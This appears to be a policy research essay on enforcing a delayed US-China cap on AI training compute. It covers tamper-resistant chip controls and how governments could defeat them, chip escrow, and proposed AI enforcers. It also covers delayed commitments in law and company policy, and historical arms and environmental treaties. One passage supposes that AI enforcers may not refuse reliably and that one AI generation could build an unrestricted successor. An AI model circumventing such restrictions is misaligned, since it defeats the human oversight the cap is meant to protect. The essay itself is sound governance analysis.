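An agreement would depend less on the leader's willingness to comply if the leader's chips blocked prohibited training. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, that checks the chip's work against a set of rules and can block work that breaks them. The chip would accept new rules only if all the governments responsible for approving them had signed them cryptographically, so no country could change the rules alone.

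This could suit a delayed cap. The two countries could install a rule in 2028 that takes effect in 2033, while neither knows whom it will restrict, and the winner couldn't remove it without the other's signature. If compute doubles every six months, chips made before 2030 would supply less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2033, so most of the chips that mattered could have the controls from the factory. (A hidden stock of the older chips would still have as much computing power as the whole world had at the start of 2030.)

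Expiry dates could weaken the arrangement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules should lapse after a few months, so that everybody has to install the latest version. If the approving governments couldn't all agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones. With only two governments, a majority requires both, so either can block an extension. If the chips stop working when the rules lapse, either country can shut down the other's data centers. If the chips keep working without restrictions, the country ahead can end the cap by refusing to sign.

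No chip is ready to help ensure that the stronger party complies. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. Barnett writes that chip monitoring has to advance beyond prototypes and become strong enough to withstand attacks by governments. Companies already sell some security hardware for chips, but Aarne and Petrie think products designed for commercial use would often not be secure enough.

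A government could attack the controls by opening the chips and disabling the second processor, interfering with the factory, or planting a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention old suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the hardware together, or that each could supply its own processor and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a sample of finished chips. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production and inspectors examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one compromised chip. But a spy who wanted to copy a powerful model might need to break into only one chip.

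Strong controls could also make a successful attack more damaging. If China bypassed the controls on its own chips, American chips would still be restricted, and China could block any change by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that uses the chips only to verify compliance would probably be more stable. Either country could leave quickly, so the first to leave would gain less of a head start.

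In a simple model, a risk of catastrophe of around 10 percent could be enough to keep a country in the agreement. This assumes that winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much to the country as keeping the present balance of power, and that leaving first gives it at most a 75 percent chance of winning. The result depends on the country being unsure of winning. If it were certain to win, and valued a catastrophe at zero, the risk would have to exceed 33 percent.

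### Computing power that a country loses if it leaves

Patell and Guest consider another approach, an escrow in which the US would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the US broke the agreement, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Because the US could keep using them in the meantime, the agreement wouldn't need to set a date for their return.

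Under Plan A's scheme for data centers in Mongolia and Canada, each country would destroy its own chips. Much of what the leader would gain by leaving in 2033 comes from the chips it could use to race, so with most of them gone, it might expect much less than 80 from leaving.

Forethought cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent, which limited defenses against nuclear weapons so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Two countries might similarly agree that each will keep a way to disable the other's AI. Neither could then expect to win by leaving the agreement unless it first built a much bigger lead.

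Neither proposal is in operation. Patell and Guest describe escrow as speculative and well outside normal national security policy, and think it very unlikely that the US would give up so much control today. A working version would have to withstand a strong country trying to take its chips back by force. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attempt, but it would have to recognize the attempt in time and be willing to act. The chips would also have to be valuable enough for the country to care about losing them, and chips worth a great deal in 2027 may not matter much in 2033 to a country that has better ones at home.

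Destroying the data centers would leave the models and research methods intact. A leader could copy its best model home before leaving and would still know how to train the next one. It could also build secret data centers while the official ones were in Mongolia. The scheme therefore depends on the same chip tracking that a simpler cap would need. It also adds the risk that a false alarm or a faulty switch could destroy a country's most valuable computers when nobody had broken the agreement.

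### An enforcer that both countries control

The US and China could instead have an enforcer stronger than either of them punish cheating. Forethought imagines the two countries building an impartial military force, run by AI systems they designed together to enforce the agreement. It also considers AI systems that would make each country keep its own promises, either by retaliating automatically against a breach or by damaging their own side if it cheated.

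No enforcer exists that could make the stronger party comply. Forethought notes that a world police force has never been feasible, because any force strong enough to control great powers would be well worth capturing. It hopes an AI enforcer could change this if both countries could inspect it and confirm that nobody had tampered with it. But Patell and Guest point out that getting AI systems to refuse requests reliably is an unsolved problem, and that one generation of AI may help build another without the same restrictions. An AI enforcer therefore requires some of the safety research that the cap is supposed to allow time for. It might be ready to enforce a later agreement, but a cap starting in 2033 shouldn't depend on it.

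A less exotic option is joint development, in which the two countries would do all their most advanced AI research in one shared project, so neither would have a private lead to exploit. They would still need to check that nobody was running a rival project. Aarne and Petrie think this is a lot to ask politically, but that smaller arrangements for sharing models might gradually lead to it.

Forethought also suggests a method that needs no central enforcer. The countries could agree to grow at the same rate, watch each other, and answer small violations with small penalties. This works if each country can see what the other has, cares enough about the future, and can't win with a single violation. The last condition is doubtful for AI, since a country might secretly assemble what it needed to win. Forethought is unsure whether any of its methods would work but is more hopeful than not, particularly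 if countries combined several.

### When a willing government can't comply

A government that wants to keep its promise in 2033 may no longer be able to, or may be unable to prove that it has. Barnett, who works at MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and how easily they could recover it.

| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | Countries learn to defeat chip monitoring; they refuse inspections; AI companies gain political influence; nobody is willing to punish violations |
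| With difficulty | Chips spread to places nobody tracks; more factories learn to make them; developers train large models across many small sites; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost certainly not | Better methods reduce the compute needed; somebody builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

A delayed cap permits almost everything in the last row until it takes effect. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model. Inspectors who could easily find the chips used for training might never find the few running the model.

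Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can prove that no copies remain. Developers routinely save many copies during training, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. If a company trained such a model in 2032, its government could order it to stop using the model in 2033 and still fail to convince the other country that the company had complied.

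Domestic politics could also change during the delay. By 2033, companies may have invested heavily in the expectation that AI will keep improving, and many people may rely on it at work or for companionship. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restrictions as they do now, but with more money and possibly with persuasive AI systems. These pressures would probably be strongest in the country that was ahead.

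Governments can't safely wait until one of these changes is about to become irreversible, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Barnett therefore recommends starting early with measures that cost relatively little. Besides tracking existing chips, governments could require new ones to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and try to keep chip production in a few places.

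## Delayed duties in domestic law and company policy

A compute cap could fail even if neither the US nor China intended to cheat the other, because each government would have to stay committed for years while companies at home lobbied it to abandon the cap. Legislatures and companies have made many such delayed commitments, and they dropped or postponed several well-known ones before they took effect.

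### Why a sincere promise can fail

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains how a government can announce the best available plan and later find it better to abandon it, even though its goals haven't changed. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of the paper's examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defenses. People build there anyway because they can foresee that once the houses exist, they will be worth protecting and the government will pay after all.

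As with houses on the flood plain, the data centers companies build before a compute cap takes effect could determine whether the government enforces it. In an invented example, enforcing a cap in 2033 is worth 10 to the government. If companies have spent the delay building data centers for serving customers, enforcement costs the economy 4 and the government goes ahead. If they have built for giant training runs, enforcement costs 15 and the government gives way. No single company is big enough to determine the outcome, so each one acts on its guess about the others. In this example, the cap holds if companies expect it to and collapses otherwise.

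Politicians who adopt a duty that takes effect years later can take credit for it immediately and leave their successors to impose the burden. As the date gets closer, the people who will bear that burden realize it and start to organize, while the people who would benefit are usually scattered and may not know they stand to gain.

### The Cadillac tax

The "Cadillac tax" had all of these problems. Part of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of March 2010, it would have put a 40 percent tax on the cost of an employer's health plan above a threshold. Many economists favored it because the US doesn't tax workers on the insurance their employers buy, which encourages expensive plans. The Senate's first version would have started in 2013. Labor unions objected, and the final law raised the thresholds and delayed the start to 2018, a year after President Obama would have to leave office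 even if he won a second term. The forecasts Congress used still counted the revenue, about $32 billion in 2018 and 2019 and much more in the following decade.

In 2015, employers, insurers and unions, which often disagree over health care, formed the Alliance to Fight the 40. They argued that the tax would soon reach ordinary plans, because its thresholds would rise with general inflation and health costs usually rise faster. Hillary Clinton, then running for president, called for repeal. In December 2015 Congress postponed the tax to 2020, and in January 2018 it postponed it again to 2022. The House voted 419 to 6 for repeal in the summer of 2019, and Congress repealed the tax that December. Congress's estimators expected repeal to reduce revenue by about $197 billion over ten years.

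The tax would have taken effect automatically, so its opponents had to pass a new law three times. They attached each change to a spending bill that the president could hardly refuse. Obama signed the first postponement although his administration had defended the tax, so opponents didn't need a change of government to get it.

A fixed compute cap could gain opponents in a similar way. Few developers could afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP in 2027, but as chips got cheaper, the cap would constrain more companies.

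### Two AI laws that slipped

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies have to manage risks, keep records and let humans oversee the system. These duties were set to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the duties.

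The Commission wanted the delay because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and some countries had not appointed regulators. It proposed to start the duties some months after the standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The change came six days before the first duties would have started. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money they could have spent later, and they will probably remember this when the next deadline approaches.

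Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 despite what EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes as his "reservations". The act covered AI used in important decisions about people, including decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Many people in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Attempts to amend the act failed in the 2025 session, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026.

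Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. The US Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026, the first time the federal government had tried to overturn a state AI law, and LawFuel reports that a judge froze enforcement three days later. The legislature then passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider concern about overregulating AI and cites the EU's decision to delay as one sign of that concern.

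The new law is narrower and focuses on telling people when automated tools materially influence a decision about them, and on what they can do about it. It is now due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The same governor signed the 2024 law and its replacement, so a change of government can't explain Colorado's repeal, and it doesn't explain the first postponement of the Cadillac tax either.

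### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards if a model reached certain levels of dangerous capability, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. An event, rather than a date, would trigger this promise, and Anthropic would judge whether the event had happened. The company dropped the promise on 24 February 2026.

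Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. Longer studies took so long that stronger models were out before they finished. Second, political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so the company couldn't count on governments to act once a model crossed a capability threshold. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

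*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, adds two arguments that the company made elsewhere. The first is that if Anthropic paused and others didn't, less careful developers might take the lead. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A cap with a calendar date avoids the second problem because it takes effect without such an admission.

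Anthropic's promise had always been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened this exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that it easily gave the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". One reader commented on the post that Anthropic employees had described the policy in just those terms more than a dozen times.

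Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They are fairly sympathetic to the change because they think it is better to admit a promise won't hold than to keep it on paper. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, but it now waits to adopt stronger ones until other companies do or until it has a clear lead.

This is stronger evidence against a limit that one company or country adopts alone than against a treaty, because Anthropic's main complaint was that its competitors hadn't made the same promise.

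### Unready, or unwilling?

An official who wants to postpone a duty will nearly always say that people need more time to prepare. Sometimes that is true, for example if the monitoring equipment for a compute cap weren't ready by 2033. But companies that simply dislike the cap will give the same reason.

| Duty | Original start | What wasn't ready | What became of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac tax | 2018 | Detailed tax regulations | Repealed |
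| EU high-risk duties | August 2026 and August 2027 | Technical standards and some regulators | Mostly kept, but 12 to 16 months later |
| Colorado's AI Act | February 2026 | Agreement on amendments | Replaced by a narrower law |
| Anthropic's pause | None (a level of capability) | Strong enough security and conclusive tests | Dropped |

The last column is probably the most useful evidence. Someone who only needs more time doesn't need a weaker duty, so a claim to need time is more believable when the postponement leaves the duty unchanged than when it comes with exemptions. The Cadillac tax looks like a clear case of opponents' influence. Tax officials still had regulations to write, but they could have written them in the two years the first postponement gave them, and the opponents had wanted repeal all along. Until the legislature replaced Colorado's law, the first postponement there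 could have passed for a request for more time.

The EU case is harder to interpret. The standards were late, but companies had asked for a pause before the Commission proposed one. Company employees also sit on the committees that write the standards, so the regulated companies had some influence over how quickly the preparations went. Better evidence will come in December 2027. If the standards are ready by then and the duties start, that would suggest unfinished preparation was the main reason for the delay, while another postponement won by the companies despite finished standards would suggest it was not.

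Anthropic's case doesn't fit the distinction very well. The security it lacked was a real gap in preparation, but the company also wrote the rule and was the only party bound by it, so it didn't need to gain influence over anyone.

If a compute treaty set deadlines for the preparations needed before a cap takes effect, technical inspectors could report which ones the parties had missed. If required equipment was nine months late, the parties could postpone the cap by nine months. But a government could still cause a shortage of inspectors by refusing to pay for them.

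All four of these cases failed at least in part, so they don't show how often delayed duties survive. Some do survive, such as the sulphur limits that Congress passed in 1990, which started on time although the presidency had changed hands. In 1983 Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, starting with people who turned 62 in 2000, and the increase went ahead under presidents of both parties. It came in steps of two months per year of birth, so no single group of voters lost much at once. A compute cap would be more like the Cadillac tax in this respect, since it would put a large cost on a few companies that can afford lobbyists.

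### When rivals for office leave each other's laws alone

Cross-party alliances got the Cadillac tax repealed. A compute cap could also be lost if one party adopts it and the other repeals it after winning an election. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002) models when such reversals happen.

Two groups compete for office again and again. The winner puts its own program in place and decides whether to scrap its rival's. A program that stands alone is worth 1 to its owner and 0 to the rival. If both programs stand, each group gets *β*, a number between 0 and 1. Each group values the next term at a fraction *δ* of the present one, and once either scraps the other's program, neither ever shows restraint again. A group that wins each election with probability *p* leaves its rival's program alone if:

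*β ≥ 1 − δ + δp*

The right-hand side is what the group would average per term if it scrapped the program, since it would get everything now and in each later term it won. With *δ* at 0.9 and even odds of winning each election, restraint lasts if *β* is at least 0.55. A group that wins 80 percent of elections holds back only if *β* is at least 0.82, because it has much less to fear from retaliation.

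So restraint needs a big enough gain from letting both programs stand, and it is easiest to sustain when neither group expects to dominate. The groups hold back because they expect to lose power, which is a different mechanism from the veil of uncertainty. Not knowing when they will lose power slightly weakens the deterrent. De Figueiredo's 2001 working paper also considers groups that take turns in office with no uncertainty, and restraint is then slightly easier than at even odds (the required *β* falls to about 0.53) because punishment is certain to come the next term.

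American tariffs are a case where one side usually won. Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 Congresses from 1871 to 1931, and Democrats in only five. The parties mostly reversed each other's tariffs whenever they could.

A group can also protect its program in advance, for instance by writing rigid procedures into the law, but this makes the program less effective. De Figueiredo finds that weak groups are the most willing to accept this loss. Suppose *δ* is 0.9, *β* is 0.5 and the rival doesn't protect its own program. The model's payoffs then imply that a group that wins one election in ten would give up to 68 percent of its program's value to make it permanent, while a group that wins nine in ten would give up less than 5 percent. In 1934 the Democrats, who had spent most of the previous decades out of power, moved much of the control over tariffs from Congress to the president,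 which made their cuts harder to undo.

*A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) models parties that divide a fixed pie each period, with the party in power deciding the shares. Compromise lasts as long as that party values sharing the pie, now and in later periods, at least as much as taking all of it today and facing a rival that does the same later.

Suppose each party values a share of the pie at the square root of its size, *δ* is again 0.9, and the odds are the same at every election. A party in power will then accept an equal split if its chance of winning each election is at most about 67 percent. If its chance is 80 percent, it will insist on about two thirds of the pie, and the weaker party will still be better off agreeing. A single compute cap can't be adjusted to the parties' relative power in this way.

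*The dynamics of political compromise* (2000) models parties whose power can last and can grow or shrink while they are in office. It finds that a ruling party's share depends partly on whether it was even stronger earlier in its time in office. It also finds that requiring a supermajority, which should protect the weaker side, can lead to less compromise. De Figueiredo's model suggests one way this could happen. If a party must control every institution to change a policy, the last party to control them all keeps its policy through the years of divided government, so it benefits for longer from taking everything it can.

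The ability to defer costs also threatens compromise. *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise* finds that close competition between parties helps them restrain spending when the government can't borrow, but can make that restraint unsustainable when it can. A delayed cap has some of the same appeal as debt, since the government that signs it leaves the burden to a later one.

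### A change of US administration

If the US signs a cap in 2027 that starts in January 2033, Americans will elect a president twice before it takes effect. If each election were a coin toss, the signer's party would have a one in four chance of winning both. The winner of the second election would take office on 20 January 2033, so an outgoing president might have to impose the cap and then leave office less than three weeks later.

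The legal form of an agreement affects how long it lasts, but perhaps less than one would hope. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, which would take votes from both parties and might make it more durable. But presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate again. Agreements that a president makes alone are even easier to leave. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and the US has since left it, rejoined it and left it again as the presidency changed hands.

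Congress could write the cap into domestic law, which a president can't repeal but can decline to enforce. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before it took effect. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept extending the reprieve for about a year, until a deal for the app's US business closed. Like a compute cap, the TikTok law was a national security measure against a Chinese advantage, with support from both parties and a start date near an inauguration.

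De Figueiredo's condition suggests that a new administration would leave a cap alone if it valued the cap enough, or if it wanted the other political party to spare one of the administration's own policies in return. It would be most tempted to scrap the cap if it expected to stay in power for a long time. A treaty has one advantage over the Cadillac tax on health plans, because scrapping the treaty would also free China from its limits, while Congress's repeal of the tax gave foreign governments no reason to object.

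American companies could also come to want to keep the cap. A company that had built its data centers to serve customers would lose out if a competitor could suddenly train a much better model. Starting chip registration and inspections soon after signing would encourage companies to build this way, because the cap would be more believable while they were still deciding what to build.

### Commitment in a one-party state

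China has no opposition party that might take power and repeal a cap. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties and can abrogate them, but it follows the leaders of the Communist Party. Ratification would therefore be quick, and the US would learn little from it about whether China meant to comply. The US Senate's consent is harder to get, so it is better evidence of US support for a treaty.

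Scholars have long disagreed about whether secure rulers keep promises better. Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire argued that a ruler who expects to stay has a reason to protect the country's future, while a bandit passing through has none. In *Power fluctuations and political economy* (2011), Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski reach the opposite conclusion about compromise between groups within a country. If the groups care enough about the future, an efficient compromise can last, and it is easier to sustain when power changes hands more often. They explain that a group can still gain from a compromise after it leaves office, so losing power doesn't stop it caring about the future. A lasting hold on power mainly increases what the group can gain by breaking the compromise.

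That result should make Chinese companies or provinces doubt Beijing's promises, but it applies less well to treaties. The other party to a treaty is a foreign government, which can retaliate no matter who rules China. Leaders who stay in office for decades would have to live with that retaliation, so Olson and McGuire may be closer to the truth about treaties.

Powerful interests can delay policies under one-party rule too. In October 2021 China's legislature authorized trials of a property tax in some cities, but the following March, with the housing market in trouble, the finance ministry announced that conditions weren't right for expanding the trials that year. Local officials can also undermine a rule that the central government wants. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect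 local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province with a large AI company might protect it in the same way. China accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency at some civilian nuclear sites, so foreign inspectors working alongside Chinese ones would have some precedent.

China's leadership can change too, and outsiders have less warning of it than of an American election. Xi Jinping will be 79 in January 2033. The Communist Party normally holds a congress every five years, and the one due in autumn 2032 would fall within weeks of the US election. Both countries could therefore have new leaders just before the cap starts. A start date in mid-2031 would avoid this and would shorten the delay to about four years, the shortest the leading country would accept in the two-country example.

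## International schedules that held and that failed

No rival powers have tried a delayed compute cap, but governments have signed other agreements whose main obligations took effect years later. They kept some of these schedules, met others late and abandoned the rest. Agreements on warships, ozone, greenhouse gases, chemical weapons and ship fuel give some idea of what could happen to a cap between its signing and 2033.

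### Warships

After the First World War, the US, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new fleets. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building large warships, scrap many of their existing ones and keep their fleets in a fixed ratio. Three months later the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). It limited the US and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a new capital ship until November 1931.

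Most of the treaty took effect quickly. The countries had 18 months from its entry into force to finish scrapping most of their surplus ships. But the totals applied to replacement ships, so they were partly a delayed limit. Britain could keep 580,450 tons at first and 558,950 once it had finished two new ships. Its tonnage would fall to 525,000 only as it replaced old ships, normally 20 years after their completion.

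Bargaining explains this treaty better than uncertainty about who would be ahead, because each country could see which terms favored it. According to a history by the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan's strategists doubted that 60 percent of American tonnage would be enough to win a war in the Pacific. Japan accepted that ratio in return for a freeze on fortifying Pacific islands, which would leave an approaching American fleet without nearby bases. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables, so the US had a good idea of what Japan would settle for. The countries were less sure how aircraft and submarines would affect the value of battleships, and the treaty called for a conference after eight years to consider new technology.

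For the first five years the countries scrapped ships on schedule and cut their naval budgets. However, the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies competed in building cruisers instead. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a limit.

The same countries tried again in London in 1930. Their new treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the ban on new capital ships to the end of 1936. The US, Britain and Japan also agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines that none of them could exceed on 31 December 1936, more than six and a half years after they signed. These totals are probably the closest historical match for a delayed cap between rival powers, but the treaty expired on the same day the totals took effect.

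Delay helped persuade Japan to sign the treaty. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, and the treaty allowed it 108,400 tons to the US's 180,000, or 60 percent. But the US planned to have only 150,000 tons finished by 1935, and agreed not to finish its last three ships before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Japan would therefore have 72 percent in 1935, falling to about 68, 64 and 60 percent as the last three ships were finished. The next naval conference was due in 1935, so Japan could bargain again before the ratio fell.

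Even with this concession, Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died of his wounds the following year. Officers who opposed the treaty then pushed its supporters out of influential navy posts. Japan invaded Manchuria, left the League of Nations and demanded the same ceiling as the US and Britain.

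Any member could end the Washington treaty for all members from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. The U.S. Department of State's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) expressed regret and noted that the limits still applied for two more years. It also rejected Japan's demand for an equal fleet, on the grounds that countries with different defensive needs shouldn't have equal fleets. In January 1936 Japan walked out of the last conference. Its navy had already requested designs for battleships far above the limit of 35,000 tons per ship, and it started building the 64,000-ton *Yamato* ten months after the treaties expired.

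Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit while the treaties were in force. But the main limits on capital ships lasted nearly 15 years from signature, and Japan followed the agreed procedure when it withdrew.

### Ozone

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It limited CFCs, chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere and were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Industrialized countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs in 1989, cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and halve it from 1998. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could start ten years later.

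When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they didn't know for certain what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, or how much it would cost to replace CFCs. Researchers soon confirmed that CFCs were to blame, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Companies developed substitutes faster than many had expected. Industrialized countries agreed in 1990 to give up CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date up to 1996.

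The protocol was easier to change than an ordinary treaty. Once it covered a chemical, a two-thirds majority of members could tighten the timetable for all of them without another round of ratification.

Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from countries outside it, so staying out meant losing customers. A fund paid much of the cost of compliance in developing countries, which had given up nearly all CFCs by 2010, as agreed. Their limits depended partly on how much they used from 1995 to 1997, which rewarded heavier use in those years. Their total use grew until the mid-1990s, though their economies were growing as well.

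Compliance wasn't perfect. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other scientists soon traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Atmospheric measurements revealed the cheating without factory inspections, but only after about six years. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the other country would have a year or less to respond.

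HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce them. Most industrialized countries had to start cutting in 2019. China and most other developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while India and some others with very hot climates have until 2028. Members will stop trading HFCs with non-members in 2033, and the last scheduled cut is in 2047. It is too early to say whether the longest delays will hold.

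### Greenhouse gases

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries for 2008 to 2012. The US was to cut its emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level, Canada to 6 percent below and the European Union to 8 percent below. Developing countries, including China, had no binding targets. The ten-year delay was meant to give countries time to change how they produced and used energy. They didn't know how fast their economies would grow or how expensive the cuts would be, but they knew enough to make informed guesses about how hard their limits would be to meet. Russia, for example, only had to keep its emissions from exceeding their 1990 level, and they had already fallen far below it when Soviet industry collapsed.

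Five months before countries agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the US shouldn't sign a treaty that seriously harmed its economy or required nothing from developing countries in the same period. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. American companies wouldn't have had to comply until more than ten years after the agreement, but this delay didn't win over opponents.

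Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, with a target of cutting emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. In 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the five-year commitment period ended. Its environment minister said that staying in would have meant buying about C$14 billion of emission credits.

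Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent. This gave it a good reason to refuse a target for that period. A similar penalty for breaking a compute cap would have little effect on a leader that never meant to renew the agreement.

All 36 industrialized countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their obligations, although nine needed credits from elsewhere. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by more than a third between 1997 and 2012, mostly in countries without targets.

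### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It banned chemical weapons immediately and gave members ten years to destroy their existing stocks, with earlier deadlines for the first 1, 20 and 45 percent. A member could ask for up to five more years. The ten-year period began when the convention entered into force, so slow ratification didn't shorten it.

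Russia and the US held most of the declared weapons, about 40,000 and 28,000 metric tons respectively. Both were mainly unsure how to destroy the weapons. Russia was short of money, and people living near American storage sites objected to burning nerve agents there. Both countries needed the extension to 2012 and missed that deadline too. By then the US had destroyed about 90 percent of its stock and Russia a little over 60 percent. Russia finished in 2017 and the US in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline.

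Both governments' requests for more time look genuine, because they kept working and the extensions did not reduce the amount they had to destroy. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they operated, so other members could see the declared stocks shrinking even when the work was late. Neither country gained much from the delay, because old chemical weapons had limited military value and were dangerous to store. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, before there was a treaty.

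Destroying the declared stocks didn't remove every chemical weapon. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over the weapons it declared, but international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine. In 2018 someone used a nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy and his daughter in England, and Britain blamed Russia. A complete count of declared AI chips would likewise miss any chips that owners hadn't declared.

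### Two rules for ships' fuel

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, has had very different results with two delayed rules. In October 2008 its members agreed to lower the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, then 4.5 percent, to 0.5 percent from January 2020. Nobody knew whether refineries could supply enough clean fuel, so the members agreed to review the supply by 2018, with the option of postponing the limit to 2025.

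The members held the review of fuel supply early. In October 2016 one study concluded that there would be enough low-sulphur fuel, while another, for shipping and oil industry groups, predicted shortages. The members kept the 2020 date. Refineries then had more than three years to prepare, and some shipowners installed equipment that removes sulphur from exhaust so that they could keep burning cheaper fuel. The limit took effect on time, and ships rarely reported being unable to find suitable fuel. The extra cost of the cleaner fuel fell sharply within months, partly because the pandemic depressed demand for oil.

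The second rule, the Net-Zero Framework, would set tightening limits on greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded them. IMO members approved a draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, intending to adopt it in October and apply it from 2028. They expected cleaner fuels to become more available but didn't know how soon or at what price.

President Trump threatened sanctions against countries that voted to adopt the framework, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. Saudi Arabia reportedly moved to postpone the decision, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to World Ports' *IMO* (2025). It needed only a simple majority, whereas adoption would have needed two thirds of the countries voting. The IMO (2025) announced that the session would resume after 12 months.

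The framework recovered some support during the wait. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the US asked the IMO in March 2026 to stop considering it, but a meeting that spring left the draft unchanged. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports that researchers at University College London counted 59 countries that backed it as a basis for further work and 51 that wanted to reopen it. Five had switched back to supporting it and ten had moved from abstention to support. The 59 backers were 54 percent of the 110 countries counted, still well short of two thirds.

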